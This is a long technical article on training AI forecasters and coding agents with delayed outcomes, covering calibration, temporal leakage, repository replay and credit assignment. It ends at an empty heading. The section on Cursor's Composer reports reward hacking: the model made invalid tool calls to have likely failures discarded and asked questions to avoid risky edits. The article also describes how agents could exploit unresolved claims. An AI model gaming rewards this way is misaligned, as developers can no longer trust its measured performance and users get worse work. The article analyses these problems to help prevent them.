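
Suppose the risk model gives a change a 1.2% chance of causing an incident, and agents report an untested case in 30% of the changes that cause incidents and 10% of those that don't. If the agent reports one for this change, the odds triple and the chance rises to 3.5%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 0.9%, so a report would change the estimate much more than the absence of one.

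The 30% and 10% are invented, and a company would have to measure them among changes with similar risk scores, or it would count the same evidence twice. That takes a lot of data. If 2 of every 1,000 changes cause incidents, 10,000 changes would include about 20 incidents. If doubts were three times as common before incidents, about 6 of those 20 would follow a doubt, compared with about 2 if doubts were unrelated to incidents. That might be enough to notice a difference, but the size of the adjustment would still be very uncertain.

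## How is a model trained on outcomes that arrive days or months later?

Researchers can train a model on late outcomes in two ways. They can replay the past by taking an event whose outcome is already on record, showing the model only what people knew beforehand, and scoring its forecast at once. Or they can ask about something that is still open, store the model's forecast, and score it when the outcome arrives. Replaying gives results much sooner, and most of the published evidence comes from it. Nearly all of that evidence concerns elections, prices and other public events, and very little concerns code.

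### Forecasting events that have already happened

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on public events. For each question, they picked a random date when betting was open and retrieved news headlines from before that date. A 14-billion-parameter model read the question and the headlines, reasoned about them and gave a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier score, and an answer without a valid probability got −1, the worst possible reward.

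The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order. Further passes led to severe overfitting because the model had already learned how the events turned out. To get more data without repeating questions, Turtel and Franklin's group added 100,000 automatically generated ones.

In *Future-as-Label* (January 2026), Turtel and colleagues generated all their training questions this way. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and wrote questions about events that would resolve later. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the later news and decided each outcome without seeing any forecasts. They dropped the questions it couldn't resolve with confidence. They trained Qwen3-32B with a group-relative method on 5,120 questions, with four forecasts for each. The reward was the log score, with forecasts limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

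The table shows the results of both experiments on later questions. The first row comes from the 2025 experiment, where the trained model's forecast combines seven attempts.

| Test questions | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
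| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, so Qwen3-32B was hardly better than that before training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model only brought its Metaculus score to 0.239, so averaging out noise doesn't fully explain the improvement. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B (0.211), which is seven times its size. On the Polymarket questions, the trained model narrowly beat OpenAI's o1 (0.202) but was well behind the market prices (0.151).

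### Why a common adjustment makes forecasts overconfident

Group-relative training often divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size, but it undermines the incentive to forecast honestly, most severely when failures are rare.

Suppose 97 of 100 similar changes are harmless, and the model's forecasts for each change are close to the correct 97%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point improves its Brier score by about 0.0006 if the change is harmless and worsens it by about 0.0194 if the change fails. The 97 gains total about 0.058, as do the 3 losses, so they cancel and the forecasts stay where they are. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every change equal influence, so 97 changes push the forecasts up, 3 push them down, and the forecasts drift towards 100%.

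Turtel and colleagues saw this in the 2025 experiment. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. But the model without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese in the middle of an answer, and the group had to add penalties for that.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for questions with any number of possible outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation has roughly the same effect as training the model on distorted probabilities. In the example, the paper's formula gives a target of 99.9% instead of 97%. Subtracting the group's average does not cause this distortion.

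### Letting the model look for evidence

In the experiments by Turtel's two groups, the model worked from evidence that somebody else had chosen. Training doesn't help if the decisive fact is missing from the prompt. A coding agent has to find such facts itself, for example by checking whether the company still holds records in an old date format.

Ye and colleagues therefore let their model search a dated archive of news and asked it about each event at several dates before the event resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. On later events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771; the scores are high because many of the questions have more than two possible answers. Training on several dates consistently worked better than training on one. A company could similarly ask its model about a code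 change at the merge, after the first hour on one machine, and after a week. These forecasts would share one outcome, so they would provide less evidence than forecasts about the same number of separate changes.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search the live web, with filters to remove anything published after the cutoff. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both. Afifi and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which the market was undecided, but the market's prices still scored about 0.19, so better forecasts were possible.

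### When the model can find out what happened

Training a model on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. If later information gets into the question, which researchers call temporal leakage, training rewards the model for finding the answer, which doesn't help it forecast events that haven't happened yet.

Limiting a web search by date doesn't keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined the pages that Google returned for 393 resolved questions with its "before" filter. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Leaks occur because publishers update old pages, sidebars link to newer stories, and the recorded dates are often wrong. A model had a Brier score of 0.10 when it read pages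 with leaked information and 0.24 when it read clean ones.

Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction markets, removed results with late dates, and had Claude Haiku judge each remaining page. Such filtering helps a great deal, but some later facts still get through. *OracleProto* (2026) found them in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. If these leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 20 results per question would meet at least one in about 24% of its forecasts. Filters can also be too strict. For a question about a meeting between Trump and Iran in June 2026, Afifi and colleagues' filter rejected a Wikipedia article about the 2018 American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal.

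The model's own training data can also leak outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that if an event resolved before that data ends, the model may recall the result instead of predicting it. *Future-as-Label* therefore used only events that resolved after Qwen3-32B's knowledge cutoff.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. A question such as "Will this happen by December?" can resolve in June only if the event happens, so a dataset of questions that had resolved by June contains too many with the answer "yes". Turtel and Franklin's group therefore tested only on questions that were originally due to close before it built the dataset. With code, failures resolve earlier than successes, so a company that collects every claim that has resolved so far will get far too many failures. It should use only claims whose full observation window has passed.

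### Replaying a repository's history

A repository is easier to freeze than the web, because Git keeps every earlier version. To replay the date function, a company would:

1. Restore the repository as it stood on the 9th, and delete all later commits from the copy.
2. Install the versions of outside libraries that were current that day.
3. Give the model the agent's change, the test log and the list of incidents up to the 9th.
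4. Let it read the code and run whatever it likes, then ask for the probability of an incident within 30 days.
5. Score the answer with the incident reviewer's verdict.

For public code, the model's training data is a bigger worry than the copy of the repository. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company that makes the code editor Cursor, cites evidence that leading models could reproduce a software benchmark's reference solutions from memory. A model that has seen the later fix to a function can recall that the function failed instead of forecasting it. Private code is safer, but a company that trains its own model on past changes, as Meta does, has to use only training data from before the changes it wants to ask the model about.

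Meta has come closest to this kind of training. Abreu and colleagues trained the Diff Risk Score on 855,282 code changes from January 2022 to early May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused an incident, and tested it on changes from July to October. In another organisation within Meta, the 10% of changes that the model rated riskiest included 39.4% of those that caused incidents. Liu and colleagues describe a more recent version built on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. But these models were trained by supervised learning to rate changes written by people, not their own work, and they didn't reason or investigate before giving a rating.

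Other researchers have replayed repositories to test agents without training them. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), agents received a past task whose original solution contained a bug that somebody later fixed. When the task description named the bug, five models fixed it in 91.23% of cases on average. When they had only the original task and needed to anticipate the bug themselves, their average foresight score was 27.59%. The agents apparently had the skill to avoid most of these bugs but didn't anticipate them, a weakness that training on outcomes might correct. *PROBE* (2026) similarly freezes repositories and uses the bugs that maintainers later fixed as its reference. This method omits bugs that nobody ever fixed, so a model that correctly predicted one would be scored as wrong.

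No one appears to have published work in which a coding agent investigates a frozen repository, makes a forecast and is trained on the recorded outcome with reinforcement learning. One obstacle is probably that failures are rare. *Future-as-Label* used only 5,120 questions, but if 2 in 1,000 changes cause an incident, 5,120 changes would include only about ten that do. A company could instead train on a more common outcome, such as whether a change needs a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 4.5% of agents' pull requests, and at that rate 5,120 changes would include about 230 failures.

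A developer could also show the model a higher proportion of failures than really occurs, as Meta did, and correct its forecasts afterwards. Meta's resampling raised the odds of an incident in the training data by a factor of about 86. Dividing the model's odds by 86 would turn a forecast probability of one in six back into 0.23%, the actual incident rate.

Good labels also take work to produce. Kurup and colleagues started with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes at Prime Video, but could confidently link only 149 changes to those incidents.

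A more basic limit is that a replay can teach an agent to forecast but not to write safer code. If the agent writes a different date function from the one in the record, that version was never merged, so it has no recorded outcome.

### Waiting for tomorrow's answer

An agent that makes real changes and waits for the results avoids that limit. Defect prediction researchers have long trained small models this way, updating them as labels for earlier commits come in, as Hesamolhokama and colleagues describe. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built such a loop for language models that forecast public events. It runs once a day:

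1. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F on a certain date. It removes unsuitable questions and keeps 500 from a balanced range of topics.
2. At 20:00, the model makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt it has to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the question, the time, the searches, the results and the forecast, and leaves the reward blank.
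3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, using a separate program for each source.
4. It matches the outcomes to the stored attempts and fills in the rewards, which are again minus the Brier score.
5. The model trains on the completed attempts. The search results don't count towards the update, because the model didn't write them.

Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested all the copies in one evening on the same 500 questions, so easier questions can't explain why later copies did better. Accuracy and the Brier score generally improved over the eight days, and the calibration error gradually fell. On a separate daily benchmark, the trained models sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

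Han and colleagues didn't block prediction markets, so some of this improvement may come from learning to look up betting odds, which aren't available to a coding agent. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved its forecasts towards the market price when the price was visible, and that hiding the price worsened forecasts several times as much as training improved them.

Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at 20:30, because some sources published late and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions. At 500 questions a day, that wastes about 180 questions and over 700 attempts, though many of those questions would have had an answer a day or two later. For their benchmark, they wait two days instead of one so that more questions resolve.

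Discarding unresolved claims would be much worse for code, where nearly all the early outcomes are failures. A company would have to keep those claims and train on corrected provisional labels.

Waiting doesn't have to slow training down, because the waits overlap. With a 30-day window, a company that starts a new batch of forecasts every day gets its first results after a month and another batch of results every day after that. But the model keeps changing in the meantime. On FutureWorld's timetable, it goes through one update between making a forecast and learning from it, and with a 30-day window it would go through thirty.

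### A new model every five hours

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, far more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on test suites and releases it. In a test with real users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase than the previous version's, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

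Composer also found ways to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

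An agent can exploit a system that discards unresolved claims in the same way. If it expects its change to fail, it scores better by making a claim that never resolves, or no claim at all. FutureWorld prevents part of this by giving the worst possible reward to an attempt without a valid probability. In the experiment by Afifi and colleagues, an attempt without a forecast earned 0.55, while answering 50% earned 0.75. A company could require a forecast for every change and write the questions itself, so the agent can't choose vague ones.

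Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users notice when the work is bad. That is true of faults that show up quickly, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a habit that causes crashes three weeks later could go unpunished, or even earn a reward if users like the code in the meantime. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision and are adapting the training to feedback that comes every few hours or less often, though adapting it to a delay of a month would be a much bigger step.

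### Learning from an outdated model's attempts

If Cursor releases a new version of its model every five hours, a result that takes 90 days to arrive would apply to an attempt made by a version about 430 releases old.

This matters because a policy-gradient update averages over attempts by the current model, while attempts by an old model show which of the old model's habits worked. Suppose the old agent rarely checked who else calls a function before changing it, and got better results when it did. The current agent may already check every time, but training on the old results would still push it to check more. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that outdated data can lead to over-optimising a behaviour after it has stopped helping. Even when rewards arrive at once, Cursor works to keep its training data fresh. It can replace the model's weights in the middle of an attempt, so later tokens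 come from a newer version.

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each old attempt's contribution by

w = π_new(τ) / π_old(τ),

the probability of that attempt under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. An attempt that the new model is twice as likely to make counts double. This gives the right average, because when the old model makes attempt τ with probability π_old(τ),

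Σ π_old(τ) · w · R(τ) = Σ π_new(τ) · R(τ).

In practice, the weights become unusable when the two models differ too much. The ratio for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1% more likely under the new model, the attempt gets a weight of about 21,000. A few attempts with weights that large can dominate the update. If the probabilities differ by about 5% per token, at random in either direction, over 2,000 tokens, then by a standard approximation 10,000 stored attempts would carry only as much information as 67 fresh ones. The problem is worse for an agent that works for an hour, because it writes far more than 2,000 tokens.

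Most training methods limit the damage by clipping. In the version that Turtel and Franklin's group used, each token has a ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the model that produced it. Once that ratio has moved more than 20% in the direction the reward pushes it, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping keeps updates small, but it doesn't make old attempts represent what the new model would do. After 430 releases, many of the useful tokens might contribute nothing.

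Weighting also can't make up for attempts the old model never made. If today's agent tests every function on a copy of the customer records and the old model never did, the stored attempts contain no evidence of how well that works.

### Putting the old question to the new model

If the claim is a forecast, the company can show the current model what the old model saw just before it made the claim, ask for a new forecast, and score that forecast when the outcome arrives. The training data then comes from the current model, however long the wait was, so no importance weights are needed.

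This works because a forecast's score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. If the change failed, we can calculate what a forecast of 80% would have scored, even if no one made it at the time, but we can't tell what would have happened if the agent had written different code.

Suppose that on the 9th the agent gave a 98% chance that the new date function would cause no incident within 30 days. When the window closes, the incident reviewer blames the function for the crash. The company restores the stored context (the repository, the new function, the test log and the agent's notes) and asks the current model for four forecasts.

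| New forecast of no incident | Reward (minus the Brier score) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.980 | −0.137 |
| 97% | −0.941 | −0.098 |
| 90% | −0.810 | +0.033 |
| 80% | −0.640 | +0.203 |

If the model gave a probability of 80% because it noticed that no test covered the old date format, training makes that reasoning more likely in future. Training on this case alone would also make the model more pessimistic in general, but training on the many harmless changes offsets this.

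The method is valid only if the original claim didn't affect the outcome. If the company would have sent the change to a reviewer after a forecast of 80%, and the reviewer would have found the bug, then the recorded crash would not have followed that forecast.

The current model also mustn't know the result. In the weeks since the merge, it may have trained on other work from the same company, including the session in which an agent repaired the date function. Asking about the original change would then test its memory. The company would have to keep such sessions out of training until it had asked the question. It should also ask only once, because of the overfitting that Turtel and Franklin's group found.

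The stored code also comes from the older agent. If newer versions write safer code in ways that the stored context doesn't reveal, the model will learn failure rates that are too high for its own code.

Re-asking makes the waiting route much like replaying the past, except that the company records the questions as they arise. The practical advantage is that a context saved on the 9th can't contain anything from the 30th. No published system appears to use re-asking for an agent's claims about its own code. Ye and colleagues do something similar for public events. Their current model forecasts each event as if from several past dates, and they score every forecast. FutureWorld instead trains on the stored attempts, which is reasonable when the model has been updated only once since making them.

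### Scoring confidence at every step

The agents described so far made one forecast, at the end of their work. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to make one at every step. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, did simulated household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld. It made six attempts at each task, and with each action it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. When an attempt ended, the agent received a reward for each stated probability, equal to one minus its Brier score against the final result. It also received a reward for succeeding.

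Four versions of this training, each with an extra term to spread out the confidence values, reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. A control version, which rewarded the agent for success and for stating its confidence in the right format, ended with an ECE of 0.43.

Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts lasted much longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps were in successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16% after training.

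The agent got somewhat better at telling good attempts from bad ones. Over the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But the improvement came mostly from recognising which tasks were hard. When Hathidara compared good and bad attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear gain for any version. In another text game, TextWorld, the agent got better at distinguishing attempts at the same task in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

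The training method may explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence at every step of that task, whatever the agent did at that step. The agent can learn what distinguishes a good attempt only from tasks with mixed results.

In a separate experiment on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks, Hathidara compared six rewards for confidence. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.56. Absolute error, which is improper, reached 0.84, about the same as the log score's 0.83. AUROC ignores calibration, so these results don't show that improper rewards are just as good. A company that merges code only when the predicted probability is above 99% needs the probabilities themselves to be right.

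The agent in these experiments learned the result as soon as an attempt ended, so the experiments don't test a wait of weeks. They do suggest that a coding agent might first learn from its outcomes which kinds of change are risky. It could probably tell a company that rewriting date functions is riskier than correcting spelling, but it might still be unable to say which of its four versions of a date function will crash.

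## Which decision gets the credit or blame when the outcome arrives?

When the export job crashes on the 30th, the company can score the agent's forecast, which gave a 98% chance of no incident. But the agent also wrote the function in a certain way, ran some tests and skipped others. The crash is the only fact the company has to train on, and it doesn't show which of these choices was the mistake. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces this problem back to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that each success depends on a vast number of internal decisions.

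### Scoring a claim and blaming an action

A claim is easier to credit or blame because the company can score any number of forecasts about the merged date function against the one crash. The same applies to work that only informs a forecast. If a model searches the customer records for old dates before it answers, the search doesn't alter the merged code, so the company can let the model investigate a stored copy in ten different ways and compare the ten forecasts' scores.

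Decisions about the code are different, because only the merged version has an outcome. If the agent wrote four versions of the date function and an engineer merged one, the other three never ran. Group-relative training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of several attempts at the same task. With only one result, the average is that result, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

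The company can't fill the group with other merged changes, because correcting a spelling mistake is much less risky than rewriting a payment system, and the comparison would mostly reward the agent for getting easy tasks. The company could run several versions side by side for different customers, but that would multiply the work for every task.

A forecast can replace the missing average. Let V(s) be the reward the agent can expect from situation s before it acts. The advantage is the actual reward minus V(s). If changes of this kind succeed 97% of the time, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, then a success has an advantage of 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 and a failure has an advantage of −0.97. The forecast must be made before the agent writes the code. A forecaster that had read the finished function and noticed the missing date format might predict 60%, and subtracting that figure would reduce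 the penalty for the agent's own mistake from 0.97 to 0.60.

### Forty changes and one outage

Suppose the agent merges 40 changes between the 9th and the 30th, starting with the date function, and the crash carries a penalty of −1. If the company treats the three weeks as one long rollout, the simplest policy-gradient method gives all 40 changes the same penalty. The agent becomes less likely to repeat what it did in the 39 harmless changes, including any good habits such as writing extra tests.

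Over many such periods the errors average out, because harmless habits turn up as often in good periods as in bad ones, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose an ordinary change has a 0.2% chance of causing an outage and a change made with some careless habit has a 2.2% chance. If every change had its own outcome, around 500 changes with the habit and 500 without would usually reveal the difference. If 40 changes share one outcome, a single change with the habit raises the chance of an outage from 7.7% to 9.5%. Detecting that difference takes around 3,600 periods with the habit and 3,600 without, each containing 40 changes.

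Discounting makes the blame less equal, but it wrongly puts the most blame on the latest changes. With a discount of 0.99 per change, the last change before the crash gets the full penalty and the date function, 39 changes earlier, gets 68% of it. If the discount applies to every turn instead, the date function gets almost nothing. A step 500 turns before the crash gets 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of the penalty, or about 0.007. At the 64 turns per task that Zhang cites, the date function is about 2,500 turns before the crash and gets less than a ten-billionth.

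*Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) illustrates the same fault with a small grid. An agent walks through three squares of fire, picks up a diamond and reaches the exit, where it receives the total of its rewards, a large negative number. Discounting puts more blame on picking up the diamond than on walking into the fire, because the diamond came later. Without discounting, picking up the diamond still gets as much blame as walking into the fire.

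For the 40 changes, the most direct remedy is to have the incident reviewer trace the crash to the date function, which can clear the other 39. This still doesn't identify which decision within the remaining change was at fault. The agent may have made dozens, and most were probably fine.

### Training each forecast towards the next

Temporal-difference learning, which dates from the 1980s, doesn't wait for the final outcome. It trains each forecast towards the one that follows it. After each step, it computes the error

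δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is any reward received at that step, and then adjusts the earlier forecast by a fraction α of that error:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ.

Suppose a model forecasts once a week whether the date function will get through its 30 days, with no discount and a reward of 1 if it does. Its forecasts are 97% on the 9th, 98% on the 16th and 98.5% on the 23rd, but the function crashes on the 30th, so the reward is 0. The three errors are +0.01, +0.005 and −0.985. Training therefore raises the forecast of the 9th, even though the change failed, because the forecast a week later was slightly higher.

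A week without a failure is evidence that a change will succeed, so later forecasts can help correct the first one. Good forecasts shouldn't drift on average. If the average forecast across all changes rises by a point in the first week, counting failed changes as 0, then the first forecasts were a point too low on average, and the company can correct them after a week instead of a month. But the later forecasts have to be right. If the model doesn't account for the export job running only monthly, its confidence will rise for three weeks for no reason, and training will carry that mistake into the first forecast.

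The earliest forecasts also respond slowly to the crash. Suppose there are five forecasts in a row and α is 0.1. The first failure moves only the last forecast, by a tenth of the gap between forecast and outcome. The second failure moves the fourth forecast by a hundredth of the gap. The first forecast doesn't fall until the fifth failure, and then only by a hundred-thousandth of the gap. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the delay. A neural network may correct them faster than this arithmetic suggests, because adjusting one forecast also changes its forecasts for similar situations.

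Eligibility traces speed this up. Each earlier forecast keeps a weight, its trace, which shrinks by a factor γλ at every step, and every new error adjusts all the earlier forecasts in proportion to their traces. When the same idea is applied to actions, the advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ = 0 gives plain temporal-difference learning, while λ = 1 passes the whole outcome to every step at once, along with all the noise from unrelated events. In the weekly example, λ = 0.9 gives the forecast of the 9th a total error of −0.78, so a single crash pulls it down sharply.

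Traces work well there because the company asks for only three forecasts in the three weeks. But traces fade with distance, just as discounting does, so with a λ of 0.9 across the 40 changes, the date function gets only 1.6% of the error on the 30th.

### Moving the reward to the step that changed the forecast

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, was designed for rewards that arrive only at the end of an attempt. A neural network reads finished attempts and learns to predict the final reward from the record up to each step. The credit for a step is the amount by which it changes the prediction:

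cₜ = R̂(steps 0 to t) − R̂(steps 0 to t − 1).

The table applies this to the date function, with invented forecasts and a reward of 1 if no incident occurs.

| Step | Predicted reward after it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the task | 0.97 | (starting point) |
| List the programs that call the function | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| Delete the code for the old date format | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| Run the tests, which pass | 0.73 | +0.03 |
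| Crash on the 30th | 0 | −0.73 |

The credits add up to −0.97, the difference between the first prediction and the outcome. Deleting the old code gets most of the blame that falls on the agent's decisions. The network couldn't predict the remaining −0.73 from the agent's work. The method adds it at the end as a correction to keep the total reward for the attempt the same, so the best policy doesn't change either. If the export job hadn't run that month, deleting the code would still have received a credit of −0.28, so the credit depends less on luck than the outcome does.

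This only works if the network has already learned to lower its prediction when the mistake is made. If deleting support for an old format has never caused an incident in its training data, the prediction will stay near 0.97 until the crash and then drop all at once, so no decision will be blamed. The network learns by ordinary supervised training on finished cases, as Meta's Diff Risk Score does, so a company could build one from old incidents. However, it would have to rate unfinished work at every step, whereas Diff Risk Score rates finished changes.

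In one of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' experiments, an agent chooses between two branches of a tree and then moves at random to the end. Every point it passes adds something to a final reward, so the effect of its one choice is hard to pick out among unrelated gains and losses, much like the date function among the 40 changes. RUDDER learned the better branch significantly faster than the alternatives, and its lead grew as the delay got longer. Across 52 Atari games, it learned faster than a standard method on 32 and ended with a higher score on 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the prediction network has trouble with very long sequences and that its errors can create false rewards.

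### What the outcome reveals about the action

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) work backwards from the outcome. If an action is more common before a certain outcome than it is in general, it probably helped bring that outcome about.

Suppose that before rewriting a shared function, the agent can check which programs call it, and that it skips the check 20% of the time. When it skips, 8% of the changes fail. When it checks, 0.5% fail. Overall, 2% of the changes fail, and the agent skipped the check in 80% of those. The hindsight ratio compares the two probabilities of skipping:

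h(skip | failure) / π(skip) = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.

By Bayes' rule, this equals the chance of failure after skipping divided by the overall chance of failure, or 8% / 2% = 4. Skipping the check makes failure four times as likely as average. For a decision that has no effect on failure, such as how to word a comment, the ratio is 1.

Velu and colleagues give the advantage of an action as

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) · Z ]

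where Z is the total reward and the average covers the attempts in which the agent took action a. With a reward of −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, skipping has an advantage of 0.08 × (1 − 0.25) × (−1) = −0.06. Checking has an advantage of 0.005 × (1 − 4) × (−1) = +0.015. These are the correct values, since skipping raises the risk from 2% to 8% and checking lowers it to 0.5%. A decision with a ratio of 1 gets nothing in either case. If the ratios were known exactly, the other 39 changes would escape blame for the crash without anyone tracing it.

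The example also shows why the method is hard to use. Checking gets no credit in 199 of 200 attempts. In the remaining attempt, the change fails despite the check, and the formula gives the check a credit of +3. The average is right, but it depends on rare, extreme values. Velu and colleagues found that training with these ratios was highly unstable even on their small grid. Limiting π/h to at most 1 made training steadier but led to worse results than their own method, which estimates the ratio differently. In the example, that limit would remove all credit for checking.

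The hindsight probability h also has to be learned from data, which a model can do through ordinary supervised learning by predicting the agent's action from the situation and the outcome. But *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the method as still largely theoretical, with demonstrations only on very simple problems. At Meta's incident rate, 10,000 changes would contain only about 20 failures. If the agent had skipped the check in 16 of them, the estimate of h would be 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points either way. This may be precise enough for a decision that comes up in every change, but most decisions come up in only a few changes, which leaves fewer failures to estimate from.

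Judging an agent in hindsight can also be unfair. Zhang separates mistakes the agent could have avoided from cases where it lacked the necessary information. If the company never gave the agent access to customer records, the agent couldn't have known that old dates still existed. Blaming it for the crash might teach it to avoid rewriting functions, when the better lesson would be to ask for access.

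### Tests with language-model agents

By the end of July 2026, Zhang's survey covered 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, 56 of which proposed a method. Many adapt the ideas above. For example, AgentPRM uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each turn, and its developers report that it needs about an eighth as many samples as restarting the task from every turn and observing the outcome. SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress and credits each turn with the increase in that estimate, much as RUDDER does.

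*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) applies the hindsight ratio. After an attempt ends, the model that made it scores the plausibility of each of its actions twice, first with the original context and then with the final result added. If an action is more plausible given the result, the ratio of the second score to the first is above 1, and the action gets a larger share of the reward. RELACE then compares the weighted rewards of actions that different attempts took in the same situation, and adds the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

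The table shows the share of tasks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and in WebShop, which simulates an online shop. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers.

| Method | Basis for credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | result of the whole attempt | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| HCAPO | plausibility of each action in hindsight | 87.0% | 68.5% |
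| GiGPO | comparison of actions from the same situation | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| RELACE | hindsight ratio and comparison from the same situation | 96.4% | 79.4% |

Dividing by the original score seems to matter. On WebShop, a version that used only the hindsight score completed 75.8% of the tasks. An action can look plausible in hindsight simply because the model nearly always takes it. But the method's weights multiply the reward, so they have no effect on a failed attempt that earns 0. A company that wants to assign blame for a crash would have to give failures a negative reward. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also say that their scores measure relevance and not causal contribution. The link to causal contribution is closer in theory. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that for pass-or-fail rewards, the exact ratio for success ranks the actions available in a situation by their expected reward, though a language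 model's guess about its own actions only approximates that ratio.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes two kinds of credit, one from the whole attempt and one from comparing actions in the same situation. The second kind gets more weight when the response is more surprising under the model's own probabilities. On ALFWorld, this method reached 96.9% success, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture on a model of the same size. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got which weights. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and another training run might give a different gap.

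In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent working on longer search tasks periodically summarises its progress and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. Training gives extra credit to cited turns in successful attempts, then adjusts that credit by comparing attempts at the same question. Searches cited in several successful attempts and no failed ones get more credit, while those cited only in failed attempts get more blame. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

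These numbers don't show which method is best, and Zhang declines to rank the published methods because their models, budgets and test conditions differ too much. Of the 27 papers on agents that the survey examined in detail, only 9 reported repeated training runs. Still, several groups have found that assigning credit to individual steps works better than giving every step the same credit, at least on tasks like these.

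### From minutes to weeks

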